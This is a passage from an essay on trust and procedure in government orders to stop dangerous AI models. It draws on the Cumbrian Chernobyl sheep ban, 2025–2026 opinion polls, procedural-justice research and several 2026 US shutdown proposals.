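In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic blames conflicts over risk on a loss of trust, rather than on public ignorance or irrationality. He sees this loss as a side effect of participatory democracy and thinks technological and social change has made it worse. A restriction on British sheep farmers shows how officials can cause such a loss in a few weeks.

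### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British hills. Scientists and ministers at first dismissed the effects as negligible. Then on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last about three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, puts the total under restriction across the United Kingdom at about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the country's flock.

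The three-week figure came from a reasonable calculation. The limit was 1,000 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram of meat, and officials had found lamb with 1,500. A lamb gets rid of half the caesium in its body every 12 days. If it ate only clean grass, its meat would fall below the limit in about a week and reach about 450 becquerels per kilogram in three.

But the grass did not stay clean, because plants in the acid, peaty soil of the hills kept taking up caesium, and the lambs went on eating it. The scientists had based their model on lowland clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it from plants. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, 26 years after the accident.

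*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on long interviews with the Cumbrian farmers. Scientists had advised them to keep their lambs, predicting that the contamination would soon fall. Those who did so ran short of grass, and some lost compensation because they had not sold in time. Many farmers accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to get rid of hill farming. They had also noticed that the scientists made a confident forecast, got it wrong and did not admit to a serious mistake.

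The farmers knew things that the scientists needed. In one experiment, scientists spread different concentrations of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on hillside plots and fenced sheep in on each. The farmers warned that hill sheep roam over open land and would waste behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

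A better leaflet about caesium would not have solved this, because the scientists themselves were wrong about the chemistry of these soils. The farmers knew little about soil chemistry, but they could see that the three-week forecast had failed. They then used what they could check to judge claims they could not, including claims about where the caesium had come from. The Sellafield nuclear complex stands close to the hills where the contamination lasted longest, and after a reactor fire there in 1957 the authorities had kept a good deal secret. Some farmers wondered whether Sellafield was the real source, and the assurances that it was not came from the same side that had given them the three-week forecast.

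Wynne's evidence is limited because he and his colleagues interviewed people in only one district, who lived near a notorious nuclear plant and had their livelihoods at stake. Interviews are also better at showing how distrust grows than how common it is. The farmers were right about fences, but they could still have been wrong about Sellafield. Similar complaints did arise in Cumbria when no nuclear plant was involved, though. *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*, a later study of the area, quotes a local interviewee on officials who searched by helicopter in May for half a million missing sheep. They were relying on figures from a June two years earlier, when there were far more lambs on the farms.

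Nisbet describes how some scientists regained the farmers' trust. Farmers helped monitoring teams measure live sheep on the farms and discussed the readings. Researchers from the nearby Institute of Terrestrial Ecology lived in the area, and some scientists stayed on farms for days at a time. The institute earned a reputation for speaking plainly and being open about what it did not know. Collins and Pinch (2014), in *The science of the lambs*, quote a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" The farmers learned to distinguish between institutions, and they never stopped distrusting central government.

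An AI agency could easily issue an order without knowing what it would disrupt. Suppose it gives a model's users 48 hours to switch to an older version, but a hospital's software staff know they need two weeks to test any replacement. The staff may know nothing about how the agency measures dangerous capabilities and still be the only people who can tell the agency that its order will shut down a booking system.

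### Judging what one cannot check

People who cannot check a decision tend to judge whoever made it. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, define social trust as willingness to rely on those responsible for managing technology, the environment, medicine or public safety. Competence, honesty and shared values recur in research on trust. *Consumers’ Trust in Different Sources of Information Related to Food Hazards*, a Brazilian study, defines trust as belief in honesty, integrity and reliability, and notes that people more readily trust those who share their values. It also notes that bad events affect trust more than good ones, which would help explain why one failed forecast did so much harm in Cumbria.

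The woman who lost her painkiller can find out whether the regulator's earlier warnings proved correct, whether it admitted its mistakes, and who pays its staff. It is harder for her to tell whether the regulator shares her values. Two regulators may be equally able and honest, but one may care mostly about preventing deaths while the other gives a lot of weight to years without pain. She has good reason to prefer the one that weighs these as she would.

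Trust may therefore work as a substitute for knowledge. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, how much they knew about each one, and how far they trusted the authorities in charge. People who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit in hazards they knew little about, but trust made no significant difference for hazards they knew well. Since hardly anyone can assess a frontier AI model, the result suggests that opinion about AI risks depends heavily on trust.

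Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with a much larger sample in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*. They asked 1,070 people the same questions about 33 hazards, including the original 25, and registered their main tests in advance. People who trusted the authorities again saw less risk, but this link was slightly stronger where people felt they knew more (0.18 against 0.15, on a scale similar to the one Allum and colleagues used), the opposite of the earlier finding. The original result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or people may have changed since 2000.

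In an analysis they had not planned in detail, Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered slightly more where people felt they had little control over the hazard. That difference is also tiny and needs its own test, but the idea is plausible. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* argues that trust becomes a condition for tolerating a risk when someone else controls the exposure. A person who never uses AI is in that position if a criminal can use it against her bank.

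Siegrist (2019) reviewed the field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. Most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about whether trust shapes attitudes to a technology or follows from them. For example, someone enthusiastic about AI may trust its regulators because they have not restricted it.

The studies by Siegrist and Cvetkovich and by Pauer and colleagues link trust with seeing less risk, but an agency that stops a model has to persuade people that the risk is high. People who trust an agency presumably believe its warnings as well as its reassurances, but these studies did not test that. Trust in a regulator might even reduce support for stopping a model for a time, if people assume that anything still on the market must be safe.

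Trust in an agency may not be enough to secure public acceptance. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* discusses research on a referendum in Storuman, Sweden, over a site for nuclear waste. People there could trust an agency's expertise and still reject the project. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg explained such cases as doubt about whether the science is complete. Such doubt could help an agency that wants to restrict a technology. A person who thinks that nobody really understands AI models may support a stop without having a high opinion of the officials who order it.

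### What people tell pollsters about AI

Most people say somebody should be able to stop a dangerous AI model. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80 percent of American adults supported federal authority to block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". In Britain, *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports 89 percent support for a power to halt AI tools that turn out to cause harm. Parker was arguing for stricter rules and works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body that ran the survey. In both questions, the danger is already established. A developer facing a stop order will often dispute the danger, so the answers are a poor guide to how people would react when the evidence is contested.

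Far fewer Americans trust the government to do the regulating. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In the Ipsos figures that Stanford HAI published, 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent, and Singapore's share was 81 percent.

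People also want more regulation in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said it had done too much. By October, 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

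Two polls in September 2026 followed a summer of security incidents and warnings from the AI industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of respondents thought a slowdown in AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly 80 percent favoured slowing or stopping development to understand the risks better (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026).

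| Poll | Dates | Respondents | Wish for control | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI's index | 21 March to 4 April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | | 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, in Parker | Late 2025 | 1,928 UK adults | 89% back a power to halt harmful AI | 84% worry that government will put the technology sector first |
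| Pew Research Center | 17 to 23 February 2026 | US adults | | 67% lack confidence in government, 59% in companies |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February to 20 March 2026 | 1,330 US citizens | 65% say government has done too little | |
| Verasight | 18 to 19 June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | 80% back a federal power to block | 49% would give government the final say, 16% companies |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | 55% call a slowdown good | |
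| Quinnipiac, in Claims Journal | 24 to 27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Nearly 80% would slow or stop development | 74% distrust the leaders of AI companies |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Americans | 66% want more regulation | 48% put independent experts among their three most trusted |

Many people must both want the power and doubt the government that would use it. If 80 percent support a federal power to block and 67 percent lack confidence in federal regulation, at least 47 percent hold both views, since the two shares add up to 147 percent. This is only a rough minimum because the figures come from different polls four months apart. A person can hold both views without contradiction, just as she can want her town to have a fire brigade and think the present one is slow.

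People can lack confidence in a government for opposite reasons, however. Some may think officials will never dare to stop a large company's model, and others that officials will stop one to punish a company the president dislikes. A stop order might reassure the first group, but it would confirm the second group's fears. The first worry seems to be more common. In the British survey, 84 percent were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. In American figures that Stanford HAI cites, 41 percent thought federal AI rules would not go far enough and 27 percent thought they would go too far. An agency should still ask people which of the two they fear, because answers to a single question about confidence would not show the difference.

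More people trust independent experts than a new federal agency to regulate AI, according to a Navigator Research poll. Respondents picked the three bodies they most trusted. Independent experts outside government and industry got 48 percent, a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33 percent, and AI companies and an international organization got 21 percent each. Seventeen percent trusted none of these. A new federal agency would employ experts too, so the 15-point gap may reflect dislike of the federal government more than admiration for expertise.

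"Independent experts" are also easy to like in a questionnaire, because respondents aren't told who they are, who pays them or what mistakes they have made. These experts could test a model but could not order it off the market. In Verasight's survey, 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, so outside testing would probably be popular. None of these polls asked whether such testing would make people more willing to accept a stop order from the government.

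### What such polls cannot show

A margin of error of 3 points covers only chance differences in who was sampled. Bigger errors can come from the questions. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, which researchers call agreement bias. If 20 percent of people agree with everything and the rest split evenly, 60 percent will agree that an agency should be able to stop AI models, and 60 percent will agree that it should not. A pollster can detect this by reading opposite statements to two random halves of the sample.

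Parker's survey used statements of this kind, and 89 percent of respondents agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Agreement bias may have inflated that figure, but it can't explain all of the support. Only 38 percent agreed that keeping up with other countries is important even if it means lighter rules, so at most 38 percent can have been agreeing with everything. Even if all of them were, about 82 percent of the other respondents still wanted proof of safety first.

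Undecided people distort the results more. In the two September polls, 55 percent of Reuters/Ipsos respondents favoured a slowdown, compared with nearly 80 percent of Quinnipiac's. About a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Among those who called a slowdown good or bad, 81 percent called it good, almost the same as Quinnipiac's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since the questions also differed, but it shows how a pollster who nudges undecided people toward an answer can turn a modest majority into a huge one.

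The same doubt applies to the 80 percent who would let the government block a model. In Verasight's companion question on publishing safety tests, the shares for and against add up to 100 percent, so it apparently had no "not sure" option. When Verasight did offer one, 35 percent were unsure whether the government or the companies should have the final say, and 56 percent said they did not know enough about that month's dispute over an Anthropic model to judge whom to trust. An agency should always let people answer that they don't know. People who have not thought about a stop order may support it at first, then oppose it after a week of news about the people it harmed.

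Attention to AI is also recent. In December 2025, only 7 percent of Navigator Research's respondents put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In October 2026 it was 21 percent, compared with 61 percent for inflation and the cost of living. Annenberg had found in the spring that 78 percent of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but people can hear about it without having weighed the case for a stop.

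Poll questions also tend to leave out what people would lose under a restriction, or to describe a loss that falls on nobody in particular. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 percent of respondents put safety before innovation and 69 percent said that staying ahead of China was important, but these were separate questions, so people could say yes to both. Reuters/Ipsos made respondents choose, and 73 percent picked safe and responsible development while 23 percent picked staying ahead of the world. An agency learns more from a forced choice, but respondents still lose nothing by giving either answer. A month before the withdrawal, the woman with the painkiller would probably have told a pollster that regulators should take dangerous drugs off the market.

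Support does seem to extend to people with something to lose. Among frequent AI users, 62 percent told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation, as did 57 percent of people who said they loved the technology. But they may be picturing rules that make the product better rather than rules that make it unavailable. An agency could make the loss personal, though still hypothetical, by asking people whether they would accept losing the AI model they use most if tests found that it could help criminals break into banks. It could tell one random group that the model would be unavailable for a month, another six months and another a year, and see how quickly acceptance falls.

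Confidence in a government also depends on who runs it. In 2024, under President Biden, Pew found that 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. The overall figure rose only from 62 to 67 percent, even though the parties had changed places. An agency that tracked only the overall figure might credit or blame itself for a change that an election had caused.

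Democrats and Republicans disagree less about whether to regulate AI than about who would do it better. In Annenberg's survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said that the government had done too little. The survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, who defeated her in 2024. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap is large, though it was the smallest for any issue the question covered. People may support a power to block AI models in general and change their minds when a president they dislike uses it. An agency could test this by telling half of its survey respondents that a Republican president had approved blocking a model and the other half that a Democrat had.

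A national poll, however good its questions, would miss most of the people whom a restriction affects most. A poll of 2,000 British adults in the summer of 1986 would have included perhaps one person from a restricted sheep farm. The people who depend most on a particular AI model may be almost as rare in a national sample, so an agency has to find and interview them, as Wynne did with the farmers.

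## Making a decision that those who lose can accept

An agency may still have to impose a restriction after identifying the people it will hurt. The woman with the painkiller will lose her tablets even if she gets a hearing, and a hospital whose booking system is under a stop order will lose it even if officials give notice. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people accept such losses more readily when the authority decides fairly. They have good evidence for this, but the effect is smaller than many of them hoped.

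### Does a fair process make a loss acceptable?

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker described experiments with simulated legal disputes. People who controlled the presentation of their own case were more satisfied with the verdict, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted a say because it might improve the result. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also want a say because they take the way an authority treats them as a sign of whether it respects them as members of the group.

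Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two explanations in 1990 by setting students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke too late to change the target still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, and the hope of a better result cannot explain that difference. Those who spoke beforehand thought it fairer still, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

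For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and about half of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or the courts, feeling fairly treated did more than getting a favourable result to sustain the belief that the authorities were legitimate. People judged fairness by whether they had a chance to speak and whether the officials seemed neutral, respectful and well-meaning.

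The weakness of such surveys is that the same person supplies both measurements. A driver may remember an officer as fair because the officer did not fine him.

Jason Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies, many of them from workplaces, in *Justice at the Millennium* (2001). On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one, people's satisfaction with a result had a correlation of about 0.6 with how fair they thought the result was, and about 0.5 with how fair they thought the process was. When people rated the authority itself, both correlations were about 0.6. This evidence is also mostly correlational, but process seems to count for relatively more in people's opinion of the body that decides than in their opinion of the decision, which matters to an agency that depends on diffuse support.

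*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) used experiments to separate the effect of the process from the effect of the result. Some were vignette experiments, which gave people written scenarios with randomly varied details, and others were field experiments with real decisions. Much of the older theory held up. Better procedures made people think the process was fairer, and people who thought so were more willing to accept the decision. But getting the result they wanted was by far the strongest influence on acceptance, and it also made people think better of the process. Esaiasson and colleagues concluded that governments can gain little acceptance by changing their procedures.

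Trials with real officials have also given mixed results. Police in Queensland ran 60 roadside breath-testing operations. At half of them, chosen at random, officers used a script to explain that they stopped drivers at random, ask for drivers' views and thank them. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, although only about one in eight drivers returned the questionnaire. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers in the scripted group were slightly less satisfied than the others, which the researchers later partly blamed on how the police had carried out the trial. In any case, most drivers who take a breath test lose only a few minutes.

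However, an agency that has decided to stop a model cannot give the model's users the result they want. It can only choose how to treat them, so even a small effect of process on acceptance may be worth having. Suppose, using invented figures, that two million people lose a model they use. If 30 percent of them would accept an order issued without a hearing or reasons, and 36 percent would accept one issued with both, then 120,000 more people would accept the order with a hearing and reasons, although 1.28 million still would not.

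Most of those two million people will never attend the hearing. The company's lawyers and a few large customers will, but everyone else will at most read about it. Much of the best evidence that fair procedures help people accept decisions comes from people who met the official in person, so it may overstate what a hearing does for the wider public.

A fair process has other benefits that do not depend on how people feel about it. The Cumbrian farmers knew that hill sheep would do badly behind fences, and a hearing is one way for officials to learn this kind of thing before they act. A careful process also gives a company fewer grounds to challenge the order in court. Someone who loses her livelihood to an official decision also has a right to argue her case.

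### What a court asked of the European Central Bank

On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a programme under which the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks had bought more than 2 trillion euros of public debt. A group of German citizens had complained that the ECB was exceeding its mandate. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had approved the programme in 2018. The German judges called that approval incomprehensible and refused, by seven votes to one, to follow it.

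The judges objected to a gap in the ECB's reasoning. Under EU law a measure has to be proportionate, which means that it suits its aim, goes no further than necessary and does not do more harm than good. The ECB had explained how buying bonds would raise inflation toward its target. But in the judges' view, it had not shown that it had weighed this against the effects on savers, pensions, house prices and government borrowing, or against the risk of keeping failing companies alive. The court did not find that these harms outweighed the benefits. It ruled that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part in the purchases unless the ECB showed within three months that it had weighed them.

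The ECB maintained that it answered to the European court, not a German one, so the two sides needed to resolve the dispute without settling which court had authority over the ECB. In June the ECB's Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of its purchases and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. On 2 July the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted by a large majority that the ECB's assessment was enough, and the Bundesbank went on buying. In 2021 the constitutional court rejected requests to enforce its ruling further. The European Commission began legal action against Germany over the ruling and dropped it that December, after the German government affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

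Many lawyers thought the ruling was dangerous because other governments could cite it to justify ignoring the European court. The judges also asked a central bank with a mandate for stable prices to weigh the interests of savers against those of borrowers, a judgment Tucker would leave to elected politicians. The remedy was arguably only paperwork, because the purchases did not change.

But the paperwork settled the matter in under two months, which suggests that the ECB could have published such a weighing in 2015 with little effort. A court is more likely to ask for one when an agency uses its powers in a way that lawmakers did not foresee, because the court cannot then assume that the legislature did the weighing. For a stop order, the statement would have to name the hospital's booking system, the small firms that built products on the model and the engineers who use it to repair software,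 and explain why the danger outweighs the harm to them.

### A restrictive decision, step by step

Weighing costs is one part of a procedure that can be quite short. The table gives an eight-step version, and the times are rough guesses for an agency with staff ready.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold published beforehand | Officials invent a standard to fit a company they dislike | Months of work, but before any emergency |
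| Evidence file | Nobody can check later what officials knew | Hours to days |
| Notice and hearing | Officials miss a fact that only the losers know | Days to weeks, unless the hearing follows the order |
| Least restrictive measure that works | The order removes harmless uses along with the dangerous one | Hours to days, to compare alternatives |
| Written reasons | Officials make up their reasons afterwards | About a day for a short statement |
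| Expiry date | A temporary order becomes permanent through neglect | None at first, then fresh work at each renewal |
| Appeal | A mistake stands because the people who made it also judge it | None if the order stays in force meanwhile |
| Review afterward | The agency repeats its mistakes | None |

A useful threshold needs numbers for the size of the harm, its probability and the period in which it might happen. An agency might announce that it will stop any model with at least a 1 percent chance of causing more than 1 billion dollars of damage within 90 days. Companies could then prepare, and a company that suspected favouritism could ask why its rival's model passed. However, a developer may aim to keep its model's risk just below the threshold. A law could also let the agency act on dangers the threshold does not cover, but for a shorter time.

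The evidence file should contain the test results, the names of the testers, any disagreement among them and the company's reply. American courts generally judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, under a 1943 Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. Chenery*. A stop order with little evidence on file may therefore fail in court even if the danger is real.

The hearing usually takes the most time. Suppose (with invented figures again) that an agency suspects a fault in a model already on the market. If the fault is real, each day the model stays online carries a 0.5 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster, an average loss of $50 million a day. Taking the model offline costs its users and developer $20 million a day. A hearing would take ten days and settle whether the fault exists.

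Stopping the model for the ten days before a hearing costs 200 million dollars. If the agency holds the hearing first, the expected loss depends on how likely the fault is. The two choices cost the same at a probability of 40 percent. At 70 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 350 million, so the agency should stop the model at once. At 20 percent, it is 100 million, so the agency should hear the company first. If criminals would need a month to learn how to exploit the fault, waiting ten days for a hearing would not reduce safety, which is a good reason to reserve immediate orders for imminent dangers.

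American law has long allowed officials to act first in such cases. In 1908, in a case about 47 barrels of poultry, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food unfit for people to eat without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards.

Choosing the least restrictive measure means comparing several. An agency could have the developer disable one capability, cut off one customer or limit the model to verified users, and have it withdraw the model only if these would not work. Each comparison takes time, and a narrow measure can fail, for example if users get around a block on one capability within hours.

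An expiry date forces officials to justify a restriction again if they want to keep it. A federal judge in the United States can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. If the Cumbrian sheep ban had carried expiry dates, officials would have had to go back to the farmers with new measurements each time they wanted to renew it. However, a needed restriction could lapse because nobody prepared the renewal in time.

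Appeals can be fast, as they are in aviation. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency is real. The board has five days to decide that question and 60 days to decide the whole case. The suspension stays in force while the board considers whether the emergency is real, so the appeal does not delay the agency's action.

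Someone other than the officials who gave the order should review it afterward. This review doesn't delay the order, although officials who expect a harsh review may hesitate over the next order.

### Who would stop an AI model, and on what evidence

Five American proposals from the second half of 2026 contain parts of this procedure. California has gone furthest in setting out the steps. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on AI safety, including a "kill switch", which had also been in a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. Under its proposal, state officials could halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would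 lose control of it. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, but the order would take effect in the meantime.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the power is for companies that refuse to contain their own systems. A company that acted quickly could therefore avoid an order. The proposal is not yet law, and California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

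Anthropic wants a judge to decide before the state can pause an AI model. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter to Newsom dated 15 October, in which the company proposed that independent evaluators report dangers to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, he or she could ask a court to pause the model's release, internal use or further development. Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly, but it also wanted narrower steps, such as switching off a single AI agent. OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations five days later and supported shutdown controls but not court orders.

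Anthropic also wrote the federal draft bill that leaked in October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own. That would probably have ruled out the June order against Anthropic's models.

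It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, would let the government stop a model. The lawmakers' summary, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), covers audits, risk plans and incident reports but mentions no such power. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* later described the act as giving the government authority to halt the deployment of dangerous models. The accounts may differ because the bill was revised.

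The bill grew out of a June discussion draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft used nearly the same threshold of 50 people or 1 billion dollars, required audits every six months and set fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation per day. A company willing to pay the fines can go on selling its model. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. The bill lapses if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what the new Democratic majorities will do about AI.

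On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists. Government agencies or testers they license would examine models for dangers to national security. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, "subject to a defined administrative process". La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that regulators could also block a model whose abilities passed a set threshold if its safeguards had not kept up.

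| Proposal | Who orders | On what evidence | For how long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California report, 16 November | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Until the imminent danger passes | A court, once the order is in force; the emergency office investigates afterward |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries | A suspension, with no length reported | The judge, before the order |
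| FRONTIER Act | The federal government, in one account | That the model is dangerous | No length reported | No reviewer reported |
| Anthropic's letter, 15 October | A California court, at the attorney general's request | Evaluators' reports and a near-term risk of catastrophic harm | A pause, with no length reported | The court, before the order |
| Amodei's essay, 30 November | The government | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outrun safeguards | No length reported | "A defined administrative process" |

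Anthropic changed its position twice in six months. In June it wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that Amodei also asked for guarantees against political favour and arbitrary decisions. In October the company wanted a judge to decide. By the end of November Amodei was writing about an administrative process again. The June order may have contributed to the first change, though the company says the October bill puts its earlier ideas into legal language.

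Sending the decision to a judge has had an extra advantage since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president cannot dismiss a federal judge. A judge therefore comes close to Majone's independent trustee. But few judges can assess a frontier model, so most would depend on the evaluators. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but the model would still run for five days if the evaluator took the full 72 hours and the department then needed two days to prepare its case. In the invented example above, where the chance of a real fault is 70 percent, the expected loss over those five days would be 175 million dollars. California's officials could act on the first day, with the court involved only afterward.

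Both routes depend on who pays the evaluators. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic proposed that companies pay into a state fund. Its federal draft, however, would let them pay auditors directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. California's advisers suggest that officials consider assigning evaluators to companies. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, CalMatters reports. A fee that does not depend on the result removes little of that pressure, because the company can still hire another auditor next year.

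The thresholds also leave out probability. The limit of 1 billion dollars or 50 people defines the size of the harm, but in press accounts neither the federal draft nor the California report includes a minimum probability. In the example of the twenty delays, the average loss from one release was well over the limit, but a company's lawyers would argue that a disaster with a 5 percent chance of happening is not "imminent". A judge would have to settle that question during the first emergency. California would also require officials to lift an order once the danger has passed, but it apparently lets them decide when that is. If an order instead expired on a set date unless a court renewed it, the company would be better protected, with little added burden on the state.

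### Too much power, or too little

Some critics think any such power is too dangerous to give to officials. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold this power. This criticism is fair to the November essay if "a defined administrative process" is all it offers. It is less fair to the California report, which provides for a court and an investigation, and hardly applies to the October draft.

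Others suspect that the rules would protect the leading companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would stifle new competitors, and that METR, one of the evaluators, has funding ties to people close to Anthropic's leadership. Anthropic's June framework addresses part of this criticism. According to The Decoder, it would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending, so a start-up would avoid the costs until it grew. The conflict of interest is a stronger objection, and one remedy is to have the state choose the evaluators.

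The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) demands evidence before the government restricts an industry. It recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of a language model called GPT-2 over fears of fake news and spam, and that nothing terrible happened after the company released it. One false alarm is weak evidence about the next model, just as 20 releases without a disaster would be in the earlier example. But the demand for evidence is reasonable, and a threshold and an evidence file that outsiders could inspect would largely meet it.

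Other critics think the proposals would stop too little. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the October draft would override state laws without setting a very strong federal standard in return. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would clarify that states keep a role, for example in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. In November, Amodei went further and wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can add to. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes this but doubts that the required tests and risk reports would have "teeth", because a company could write one report for the law and keep another for its own use.

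This is a serious problem for every proposal in the table. An order needs evidence, much of which is inside the company, and a report a company writes to satisfy a regulator may leave out the finding that would justify a stop. Evaluators who work inside the company and can talk to its engineers would help more than a higher fine. Amodei proposes such evaluators, although thezvi writes that companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised.

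Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would have more democratic authority than an agency's order, because elected politicians would have chosen it. But someone would still have to decide which models are too powerful, and a developer who disagreed would want to see the test results and have somewhere to appeal.

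## Involving the public before the decision

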